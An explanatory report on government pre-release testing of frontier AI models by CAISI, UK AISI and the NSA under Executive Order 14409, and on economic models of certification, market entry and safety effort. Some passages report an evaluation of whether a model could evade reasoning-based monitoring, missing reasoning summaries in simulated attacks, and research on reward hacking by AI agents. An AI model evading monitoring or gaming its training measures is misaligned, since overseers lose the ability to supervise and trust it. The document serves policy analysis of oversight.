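# Unintended market effects of government safety tests on AI models before release

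## How governments test AI models before release

A pre-deployment test examines an AI model's abilities or safeguards before its general release. Two government bodies now run such tests regularly: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They look mainly for abilities that bear on national security, above all the ability to help someone break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give these bodies access to their models under voluntary testing agreements.

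Officials test AI models for security reasons, but they test the products of a few large firms, which may change how those firms compete with others. Testing may entrench these firms, help them sell to the government, or tie them so closely to the testers that safety work suffers. Assessing these concerns requires knowing what happens in a test and what a test does not determine.

### One model's path through a test

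OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes outside testing from the developer's perspective in unusual detail.

A publicly available model refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who sees only that version learns little about the abilities behind the refusals. For this reason, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, a "helpful-only" version of Astra without the usual training to refuse.

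The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was first called, described four methods for testing models. Staff put large sets of questions to a model, which is quick but shallow. In red-teaming, experts spend time trying to get harmful help from the model and break its safeguards. In "uplift" studies, researchers compare what people can do with the model to what similar people can do with existing tools such as a web search. Testers also let the model act as an agent, with a browser or other software, to see what it can do on its own.

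The institute's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models and saw accuracy rise from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Hacking tests now go well beyond questions. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with benchmark tasks, simulated computer networks and checks on its safeguards, and the model became the second to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations.

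As part of its work on Astra, which OpenAI reported, UK AISI examined whether people could still supervise the model by reading its written reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve 30.9-minute mathematics problems half the time without writing down any reasoning, compared with 3.6-minute problems for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about what its reasoning should contain in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI concluded from these results that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It did not test evasion directly, could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and noted that limited time had restricted the depth of its analysis. Private testers also evaluated the model, including Irregular, a security laboratory, which found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared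 with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testers report their findings to the developer, who can then fix defects. For instance, UK AISI told OpenAI that summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from up to 80% of some long simulated attacks, and that this could undermine monitoring if it persisted after release. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), companies normally use the results to strengthen their safeguards and make better-informed decisions about release. NIST likewise refers to "voluntary product improvements".

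The developer decides what to do next. At OpenAI, an internal safety group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership judged that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. UK AISI has said since its founding that it is not responsible for such decisions.

### What the two institutes are, and what they cannot do

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up under a 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name follows a September order from President Trump telling federal agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence". The change still confused some agencies in December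 (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Most documents about the center's testing predate the new name, so this report calls it CAISI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the current mandate. Staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. They get help from other departments, and the May 2026 agreements also allow tests in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not been released. The same staff also act as the industry's main point of contact in the government and represent American interests against what the mandate calls "burdensome and unnecessary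 regulation" by foreign governments.

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. Several of its leaders came from the companies whose models it tests, including its chief technology officer, who used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator", shares information with companies on a voluntary basis, and does not aim to designate any system as safe.

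Neither body can make a developer hand over a model. In September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved partners only, without giving UK AISI access beforehand. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that similar American organisations did get access and that this was the first Anthropic model to bypass the institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, who said that a body "has no teeth" if it relies on developers to volunteer their models.

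A test under an agreement differs from a licence, which a firm needs in order to sell its product legally. It also differs from certification, in which an outside body finds that a product meets a standard, and buyers or regulators rely on that finding. UK AISI does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate. It publishes only some of its results, and it keeps its methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare for them. There are also few standards to certify against. In 2024 the institute wrote that the field had virtually no established standards of best practice, and in late 2026 CAISI was still collecting public comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift.

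Buyers may treat a government test as a certificate, even though no one has issued one. Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* suggests that procurement teams may first have seen government testing as a form of reassurance. It warns that organisations still have to do their own checks, because whoever deploys an AI service is responsible for it. Developers have some reason to encourage the confusion. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announces the company's agreements with both institutes and calls rigorous testing essential to "trust and confidence" in advanced AI. These sources show how buyers could come to mistake a test for a certificate, but they don't prove that any customer has chosen a model because a government tested it.

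### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 the United States added a second arrangement, centred on the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence service. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Most of the order deals with defending computer networks. Section 3 covers models before release, and it gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build the following scheme with other agencies.

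The officials first develop a classified benchmark, a test whose content and pass mark are secret. It measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", not the biological and chemical risks that CAISI examines. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they may withhold them.

The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, then determines which models count as covered frontier models, meaning models whose hacking ability passes the secret threshold. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes a post by Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Presumably the NSA still needs a copy of the model to run its benchmark, so a developer that shares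 nothing could delay the label until release. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will pass the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, although it usually can for a federal standard. A developer that disputes the label cannot use the order as grounds to sue, because section 5 states that the order creates no right enforceable in court.

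A developer that joins the voluntary framework then gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The terms must protect confidentiality and intellectual property. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the shorter period a "game changer" because laboratories could now comply without delaying their releases.

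A developer could wait more than a month between handing over a model and selling it generally. Under the order, the 30 days end when the model is released to partners, who then have it for a further period before the public does. The order sets no length for that period. Breaking Defense describes the window as 30 days before publication, with agencies and partners both looking at the model during that time, which may be a little optimistic.

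Developers and the government together choose the trusted partners, which are organisations that can use a covered frontier model before general release. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners. Ropes & Gray expects that the process could create tiers, with some companies getting the most capable models before their competitors. The "covered" label exposes a model to review but might also bring it customers, because Section 2 directs CISA to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

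Under its closing clause, nothing in Section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck calls voluntary review "the legal ceiling" on what a president can do without Congress, since existing national-security statutes offer no obvious basis for compelling a developer to submit a model. Still, the government has other means of pressure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

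The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, says a voluntary scheme of this kind could leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline to join, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Ropes & Gray, by contrast, expects firms to come under pressure to join, because a voluntary framework that most of an industry has joined tends to become an expected standard of care, and firms that stay out risk their reputations. This pressure matters more for competition than the gaps do, because a small firm could then face a requirement that no legislature had passed.

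### Three suspected effects

Accreditation lock-in is a lasting advantage that a firm, product or tester has because it was approved early and is costly to replace. One sign of it would be customers staying with an early-tested firm after an untested rival offered them an equally good model at a lower price.

A procurement advantage is a better chance of winning government contracts that comes from having been tested rather than from having a better product. If it existed, tested firms would win more often than untested bidders whose models matched theirs in quality and price. Testing could plausibly affect contracts, since NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports AI evaluation during federal procurement.

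Dependence means that the tester needs the firm's cooperation, or the firm needs the tester's goodwill, so much that either changes its conduct. It would show if a tester softened or held back a finding to keep its access, or if a firm gave up a safety practice or a public criticism to stay on good terms with officials. The Mythos 5.1 case shows that UK AISI needs something Anthropic can withhold, but not that the institute has ever changed a finding to get it.

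### Why the success of tested firms proves little

Comparing tested firms with untested ones would not reliably show the first two effects, because the testers start with the leading firms. The tested firms are doing very well, but they would probably be doing well without the tests.

UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it lacked the capacity to test every released model, so it chose models by their estimated risk, based on how much computing power was used to train them and how widely available they would be. Computing power on that scale is expensive, and widely used models tend to come from firms with many customers. The American order selects models in a similar way, since only very capable models can pass the NSA's threshold. As of May 2026, CAISI's announced partners were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, all established companies.

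The difficulty is easy to write down. Let Y be some measure of success, such as the number of federal contracts a firm wins. The observed gap between tested and untested firms then has two parts:

observed gap = (Y of tested firms − what Y would have been for those same firms without tests) + (what Y would have been for those same firms without tests − Y of untested firms)

The first bracket is the effect of testing on the tested firms, and the second is the advantage they already had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tested firms win 60 contracts each and untested firms win 10. If the tested firms would have won 55 without tests, testing accounts for 5 of the 50 extra contracts. If they would have won 20, it accounts for 40. The observed figures are the same in both cases, and nobody can observe how many contracts the tested firms would have won without tests.

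Researchers in other fields have ways around this, but those methods work poorly for AI. Comparing a firm before and after it signs an agreement would also capture the effects of other events around the same time. For example, CAISI announced three new agreements on May 5, 2026, and the president signed Executive Order 14409 four weeks later. Researchers can usually compare products just above and just below a threshold, which should be nearly alike except for the label, but here the threshold is classified. There are also so few firms that one large contract or one bad product could distort any average.

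CAISI evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both "open-weight" models that anyone can download. These evaluations do not fill the gap in evidence on the market effects of testing. They cover a foreign rival's products, and no one would expect them to help DeepSeek win a US government contract. The developers also differ from OpenAI and Google in nationality, business model and relations with US officials, and any of these differences could matter more than a test.

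The missing comparison also weakens the defence of testing. A tested firm that lost ground to a newcomer might have lost it faster without testing. Tests could also burden the leading firms by causing delays and exposing their secrets, with their size and money hiding the effect.

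## What economic theory predicts about testing, entry and safety effort

Nobody can observe how tested AI firms would have done without the tests, so economic models are useful mainly for working out what to look for. Economists built most of these models decades before governments tested AI, to study licensed professions, product labels and auditors. The models give different predictions about whether testing hurts newcomers, largely because they make different assumptions about whether a firm can sell without a test and what buyers learn from one.

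### Standards that an industry sets for itself

In many markets, sellers know the quality of their goods but buyers don't. Buyers then pay a price that reflects average quality, the best sellers leave because that price is too low, and average quality falls. *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (Leland, 1979) showed that this deterioration is a general phenomenon, and that a minimum standard, which bars sellers below some level of quality, can make society better off in a number of cases. Leland also found that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high.

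A hypothetical market shows why. Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and production costs nothing. There are as many buyers as sellers, and each buyer wants one unit, which they value at its quality times a personal weight, also spread evenly from 0 to 1. A minimum quality standard of L removes every seller below L, so average quality rises to (1 + L)/2 and supply shrinks to 1 − L. The price settles at L(1 + L)/2, the most that the last buyer served will pay.

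- The total value of all purchases is (1 − L)(1 + L)²/4, which peaks at L = 0.33.
- Sellers' total revenue is L(1 − L²)/2, which peaks at about L = 0.58.

Sellers prefer the stricter standard because scarcity raises the price, and they ignore the loss to buyers who can no longer get the product. A firm that is certain to pass would want an even stricter standard, since the price per unit keeps rising with L.

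Later work disputes parts of this theory. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that markets with uninformed buyers tend to deteriorate, but found that licensing is not always desirable under a different assumption about suppliers' costs. The economist Jonathan Berk goes further in an interview with Stanford GSB (2018). In his model, prices are already lower because charlatans are present, so forcing them out reduces competition and raises prices. Even telling consumers which sellers are good leaves them worse off in the model. This result is relevant to government AI tests because they sometimes inform people but exclude no one from the market.

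Leland's prediction depends on sellers who don't meet the standard being kept out of the market. It would start to apply to AI if large customers refused to buy untested models and the leading developers helped write the tests. We would then expect the tests to require more than is necessary for safety, especially more of what the leading developers already do.

### A cost that weighs more on small firms

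A leading firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs sufficiently more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a dominant firm that sets the price and a "fringe" of small rivals that accept that price. Each small firm produces until its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals the price. A rule that raises this cost makes the small firms produce less, which pushes the price up. The dominant firm gains if, at its original output, the rule raises the price by more than it raises the firm's average cost.

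Their condition can be rearranged to give the size of the price rise:

price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost × (1 − σ)s / [(1 − σ)s + d]

Here σ is the dominant firm's market share, s is the elasticity of the small firms' supply (how strongly it responds to price) and d is the elasticity of buyers' demand. If the dominant firm has 60% of the market, s is 2 and d is 1, the price rises by 44% of the increase in the small firms' costs. A rule that adds $1 per unit to those costs therefore benefits the dominant firm if it adds less than 44 cents per unit to the dominant firm's own costs. With an 80% share, the threshold falls to 29 cents because the small firms have less output to withdraw.

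Salop and Scheffman argued that raising rivals' costs is a more credible strategy than selling below cost to ruin a competitor. The leading firm doesn't have to sacrifice any profit in the short run, and the strategy can work even if its rivals stay in the market. They gave the example of a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the leading firm.

The cost of preparing for an AI test is mostly fixed, meaning that it doesn't grow with sales. The formula above doesn't cover fixed costs, and Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional literature concentrated on variable ones. Fixed costs matter when a firm decides whether to enter a market. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models competition between two developers, where the second enters only if it would win the customer and its operating profit would exceed the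 cost of entry.

Suppose preparing for a test costs $2 million in engineers' time, legal work and secure access. That is 0.02% of annual revenue for a firm with $10 billion a year, and 4% for a firm with $50 million. If both firms keep a tenth of their revenue as operating profit, the test takes 0.2% of the large firm's annual profit and 40% of the small firm's. An entrant that expected $11 million of operating profit from a new model, against $10 million of entry costs, would stay out of the market if it had to spend another $2 million on the test.

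For now, though, the small firm can decline the test, and the testers mostly approach the large firms. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, modelled a market in which this difference in scrutiny helps newcomers. An established company and a new one each train a simple statistical model. Each divides its training data between performance and safety, and the two goals partly conflict. The established company must meet a stricter safety limit to avoid damage to its reputation, so it sacrifices some performance. The new company can therefore match its performance with less data, and needs only a finite amount even if the established company has unlimited data.

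This advantage depends on the gap between the two safety limits. With parameters taken from research on language models, the data an entrant needs is roughly proportional to the gap raised to the power −2.94, and the exponent changes to −3.94 as the gap narrows. Halving the gap would multiply the data required by about 8 at first, and later by about 15. If these results carried over to AI testing, extending the same tests to everyone for fairness would remove the newcomers' advantage. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers, since the companies in the model fit linear regressions and compete only on data. The direction of the effect also depends on the assumption that safety work makes a product worse for its users, which may not hold for, say, a cybersecurity tool for hospitals.

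### What a pass is worth to a firm that buyers doubt

Whether a test benefits a seller depends on both its cost and how much a pass changes buyers' beliefs. In the signalling model of *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026), buyers pay the value of a good item multiplied by the probability they assign to it being good. A seller that nobody trusts therefore has the most room to raise its price by passing.

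Return to the two firms, and suppose that a reliable model is worth $100 to a customer and an unreliable one nothing. Buyers are 95% sure that the large firm's model is reliable, but only 50% sure about the small firm's, so they pay $95 and $50. A reliable model passes the test 90% of the time and an unreliable one 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the buyers' belief after a pass is

prior × 0.9 / [prior × 0.9 + (1 − prior) × 0.2]

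This gives 99% for the large firm and 82% for the small one. The price gap shrinks from $45 to $17. If the small firm earns its $50 million of revenue from a million customers, a pass is worth about $32 million a year to it, or sixteen times the cost of preparing for the test.

If the small firm failed the test, buyers would put the chance that its model is reliable at 11%, and the average price over passes and failures is still $50. A firm that knows no more than its customers therefore gains nothing, on average, from an honest test with public results. A firm that already knows its model is reliable does gain, because it can expect about $75.

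Firms that skip the test may also suffer. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* holds the price of uncertified goods fixed, but in other models it falls because buyers wonder why a seller has no certificate. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) spreads quality evenly from 0 to 1, so without certification every good sells for 0.5. If certification costs 0.25, sellers with quality above 0.5 buy it and everyone else's price drops to 0.25. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim found that certification can make the uncertified part of a market collapse. A good small firm that couldn't raise the $2 million might therefore do worse than if there were no tests, even though testing is voluntary.

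The effect of a test also depends on who requests it. Stahl and Strausz (2012), in *Certification in Concentrated Markets*, showed that a test works as a signal when the seller requests it and as an inspection when the buyer does, and that society is better off when the seller requests it. On that reasoning, a government should let unknown developers apply for tests, not just test developers it chooses. Certification might also help newcomers that a platform wants to shut out. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models AI agents that act for users on other companies' platforms, and in that model certification gives an agent protection against exclusion.

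All of this assumes that buyers see the test results. Because so many results are secret, customers may know little more than that a firm has a testing agreement, which doesn't show whether its model passed. If customers still favor firms with agreements, the advantage goes to the firms that the testers approached first, and the newcomer gets none of the benefit described in the example. Drug approval is a useful comparison for this kind of early-entrant protection.

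### Why a single tester may reveal little

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in a class of markets, a profit-seeking certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it still captures a large share of the gains from trade. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

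With Strausz's even spread of quality and costless testing, a certifier that publishes exact quality does best by charging 0.25. Only sellers in the upper half will pay that, so it earns 0.125 per seller in the market. If it instead publishes only that a seller came to it, and buyers treat all other goods as worthless, every seller must come. Certified goods then sell for the average quality of 0.5, and the certifier can charge almost all of that. It earns about four times as much because sellers will pay to keep buyers from treating their goods as worthless.

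Both national institutes are secretive, and neither has a close substitute in its own country. But they work for governments and do not depend on certification fees, so they lack the motive for secrecy that the certifier has in Lizzeri's model.

A public-spirited tester could also choose to give vague results. Harbaugh and Rasmusen point out in *Coarse Grades* that voluntary labels tend to be coarse. For example, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its exact energy use. Asseyer and Weksler, in *Certification Design with Common Values*, found that a regulator who wants a transparent market prefers a less precise test that more sellers will take. Vague results therefore aren't enough to show that a tester is exploiting its position.

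### Why honest testing tends towards one tester

Strausz studied whether a certifier that could take bribes would stay honest. A different seller arrives in each period and either buys an honest certificate at price p or bribes the certifier to give its product the top rating. Buyers discover the true quality after they use the product, and they never again trust a certifier that lied. The certifier compares the bribe it could get today with the future fees it would lose. Strausz's condition for honesty simplifies to

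λ(1 − p) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c)

The left side is the largest bribe that a low-quality seller would pay, multiplied by λ, the fraction of the bribe's value that reaches the certifier. On the right side, c is the cost of a test, (1 − 2p)(p − c) is the profit from one period of honest work, and δ is the weight the certifier puts on the next period relative to this one.

With p = 0.25, c = 0, λ = 1 and δ = 0.9, the bribe is worth 0.75 and the future fees are worth 1.125, so the certifier stays honest. If two certifiers share the work equally at the same price, each one's future fees are worth only 0.56, and both would take the bribe. In some cases a higher price would keep them honest, but a sole certifier can stay honest at a lower price. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly and that price competition tends to leave one firm in the market.

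*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises a similar concern about private AI testers, warning that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may end up "rubber stamping" them. The paper suggests looking at payment by insurers or regulators instead, but says evidence for this is limited. Simulations haven't settled how testers that are captured by the companies they examine affect the rest of the market. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), making evaluators depend on developers for revenue raised market concentration slightly when the simulated firms followed simple rules, and lowered it slightly when language models played the firms. The rise was not statistically significant, and the fall came from two runs.

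Strausz's argument applies only partly to government testing. His certifier stays honest because it fears losing future customers if the public stops trusting it. A government institute depends on developers more directly, because they decide whether it sees their next model. If developers mainly want a tester that the public believes, they will keep working with a strict one, and Strausz's argument holds. If they mainly want to avoid bad news, the institute's desire for future work pushes it towards leniency. The Mythos 5.1 case doesn't show which motive dominates.

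The economic model also assumes that buyers find out whenever the certifier lies. Someone who buys an AI model for office work may never learn whether it could have helped to design a pathogen, and outsiders can't check a classified test. A tester that lied would then lose its reputation only after a disaster or a leak.

### Failed tests that nobody hears about

A developer might take several tests and mention only the one it passed. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites the case of Meta, which privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before it released Llama 4.

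*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) analyses a market in which sellers can apply to a strict certifier and, if it rejects them, move on to a lenient one. Sellers don't know their own quality at first. Certifiers keep rejections secret because sellers would avoid a certifier that disclosed them.

Suppose half of all products are good and worth $100, and the other half are adequate and worth $40. The strict certifier passes only good products, and the lenient one passes both kinds. Waiting for a second test costs a seller 10% of the price. If every seller goes straight to the lenient certifier, products sell for the average of $70. One seller can then do better by trying the strict certifier first, because it gets $100 half the time and $63 ($70 less 10%) the other half, or $81.50 on average. So every seller does this. Buyers then realize that any product with a lenient certificate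 has failed the strict test, and they pay only $40 for it, which leaves the seller $36 after the delay. Sellers now average $68, down from $70.

If a regulator made all rejections public, trying the strict certifier would bring in $68 and going to the lenient one $70, so every seller would choose the lenient one. Sellers would gain $2 on average, but buyers could no longer tell good products from adequate ones. Farhi and colleagues found that compulsory disclosure never harms sellers as a group and may help or harm buyers. They add that the case for disclosure is stronger if buyers are naive, and I suspect that many buyers of AI services are naive about testing.

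Products in this economic model can't change between tests, but AI systems can. A developer that fails a test privately, repairs its system and then passes may be doing exactly what the testers want. This differs from failing one test and looking for an easier one, but outsiders can't tell the two cases apart unless someone publishes the test dates and the changes made between tests.

More disclosure might also make testers less honest. In *Informational opacity and honest certification*, Pollrich and Wagner argue that a certifier reduces the threat of capture by revealing less precise information, partly because vague grades limit the bribes a seller can offer. Farhi and colleagues were concerned with whether an application becomes public, not with how exact the grade is, so the two arguments do not directly conflict. A tester could publish a list of every test it ran and still report the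 results in broad categories.

### What happens to safety work outside the test

Tests may change how firms make their products as well as how they sell them. The simplest prediction is that tests raise quality. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) modeled sellers who choose the quality of their products. They found that a certifier leads sellers to raise quality, though not to the level they would choose if buyers were fully informed.

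This prediction changes when quality has several parts and the test covers only some of them. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who divide their effort among several tasks. Paying for a task that is easy to measure can draw effort away from one that isn't, so a fixed wage may be best even when good measures of output exist.

Apply this to a developer that does two kinds of safety work. Let e₁ be its effort on dangers the government tests for, such as hacking, and e₂ its effort on dangers outside the test, perhaps bad medical advice. The cost of this effort is

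(e₁² + e₂²)/2 + g·e₁·e₂

where g, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how the two kinds of work interact. When g is positive, more of one makes the other costlier, for example because the same engineers do both. The developer gains r₁ and r₂ per unit of effort for its own reasons, such as fewer lawsuits. Testing adds a bonus b to each unit of tested work, perhaps through a faster release or a government contract. The developer therefore maximises

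(r₁ + b)e₁ + r₂e₂ − (e₁² + e₂²)/2 − g·e₁·e₂

At the maximum, one more unit of each kind of work brings in exactly what it costs:

r₁ + b = e₁ + g·e₂

r₂ = e₂ + g·e₁

Solving the two equations gives

e₁ = (r₁ + b − g·r₂)/(1 − g²)

e₂ = (r₂ − g(b + r₁))/(1 − g²)

When r₁ = r₂ = 1 and g = 0.5, both efforts are 0.67 without a bonus. A bonus of 0.5 raises tested effort to 1.33 and halves untested effort to 0.33. A bonus of 1 reduces untested effort to zero.

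Total safety effort rose in this example, from 1.33 to 1.67, but whether the public is safer depends on how much each kind of work protects it. Each unit of bonus adds 1/(1 − g²) to tested effort and removes g/(1 − g²) from untested effort, so the bonus does net harm only if a unit of untested work protects the public more than 1/g times as much as a unit of tested work. With g = 0.5, that means more than twice as much. Governments chose to test for hacking and biological weapons because they regard these dangers as especially severe, which makes net harm less likely but doesn't rule it out.

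If g is negative, the two kinds of work help each other. For instance, better monitoring of a model's behaviour could catch both hacking attempts and bad medical advice. With g = −0.5, both efforts start at 2, and the same bonus raises tested effort to 2.67 and untested effort to 2.33.

The prediction therefore depends mainly on the sign of g, which theory can't determine. The sign probably varies by task. Work that makes a model refuse questions about one particular pathogen has few other uses, while securing the company's computers protects against many dangers. It may also depend on how much time a company has, since one that needs to release a model next week can't hire more engineers before then. The size of b is equally uncertain. If tests bring no commercial reward, b is zero and this kind of distortion disappears, and so does the push to do more of the tested work. Car makers' response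 to crash tests is one place to look for such shifts outside AI.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the same theory to the training of AI agents. They proved that an agent puts too little effort into qualities that its training doesn't measure. They also argued that measures cover an agent's behavior less well as it gets more tools, because the number of possible interactions between tools grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Their agent has a fixed budget of effort, so more effort on one quality always means less for the others. A company can expand its budget, so their result doesn't establish what developers will do.

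### Recent models of AI rules and audits

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, modelled an AI vendor that must meet a visible requirement before a customer will buy. The vendor does just enough to meet it. How much the vendor then spends on reducing harm depends on the chance that someone will catch a problem and on the penalty if they do. A customer that can't easily switch suppliers has less reason to monitor the vendor, so lock-in reduces safety work.

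In their illustrative example, the best level of safety work is 0.60. A vendor with a locked-in customer and no independent audit chooses 0.23. Making it easier to switch raises this to 0.33, and adding a strong independent audit raises it to 0.60 and eliminates the expected harm. This is about as favourable to outside testing as any of the formal results. However, the audit works by exposing the vendor to penalties, and its effect in their equation is multiplied by the size of the penalty. CAISI and UK AISI can't fine anyone under their testing agreements. Under the model, these tests will therefore do little unless developers lose sales or contracts because of bad results.

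The effect of a rule also depends on which company in the supply chain it applies to. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a general-purpose developer that invests in safety first and a specialist that then adapts the product and can invest more in safety. They found that a weak minimum standard on the specialist alone can reduce safety.

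Suppose the two firms split revenue equally, revenue is twice the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each firm adds 0.5 and final safety is 1. If a rule requires the specialist to deliver final safety of at least 0.9, the general developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to supply all the required safety, which still earns the specialist a small profit. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9, and safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

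This kind of backfiring shouldn't occur with government testing, because the tests apply to general-purpose developers. In a numerical example by Laufer and colleagues, a standard for the general developer alone improved safety slightly, and standards for both firms improved it more. The danger would arise if governments instead dropped tests of general models and relied on weak rules for the hospitals and banks that use them.

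*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a single developer that sells access to firms that build on its AI and bear the costs of safety failures. More competition among those firms generally leads to more investment in safety. Testing could therefore weaken the incentive to invest in safety if it burdened those firms and drove some of them out of the market. The paper's economic model leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main reason governments test AI models.

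### Where the predictions conflict

Most of these conflicts come down to facts that researchers could in principle observe, although secrecy will make some of them hard to get.

| Question | One prediction | Conflicting prediction | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does testing keep newcomers out? | Yes, if rules raise rivals' costs more than the leader's (Salop and Scheffman) | No, if a pass raises trust most in firms that buyers doubted (*Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*) | Whether small firms gain more in price and sales from a published pass than large firms with similar models, after test costs |
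| Should small developers face the same tests as large ones? | Yes, because sellers of good products can then prove their quality (Stahl and Strausz) | No, because lighter scrutiny is what lets newcomers catch up (Jagadeesan and colleagues) | Whether entry rises or falls after a government extends its tests to smaller developers |
| Is one tester better than several? | Yes, because a sole tester has more to lose by lying (Strausz) | No, because competition can lead to full disclosure (Lizzeri) | Whether a second tester's arrival brings more detailed results, more undeserved passes, or both |
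| Does precise disclosure help? | Yes, because better information gives sellers a reason to raise quality (Albano and Lizzeri) | Not always, because vaguer grades make capture harder (Pollrich and Wagner) | Whether independent retests find more errors in the developer's favour when the tester publishes exact scores |
| What happens to untested safety work? | It falls if it competes with tested work for effort (Holmstrom and Milgrom) | It rises if the two kinds of work help each other (the same equations with g below zero) | Whether surprise tests of other dangers show worse or better results after a new government test begins |
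| Do outside tests make vendors reduce harm? | Yes, if the tester is independent and bad results bring penalties (Burnat and Davidson) | Hardly, if bad results cost the vendor nothing (the same model with no penalty) | Whether developers fix more of the reported defects when a sale or contract depends on it |

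## Who takes part in government testing and who sees the rules

Several of the economic predictions depend on which developers can get a test and which of them know the rules in advance. Outsiders can name most of the developers that take part but know much less about the rules, because the White House has kept its framework for reviewing models secret.

### Developers with testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI have let the US government test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida. On May 5, 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, so signing early did not guarantee that a developer would keep its original terms.

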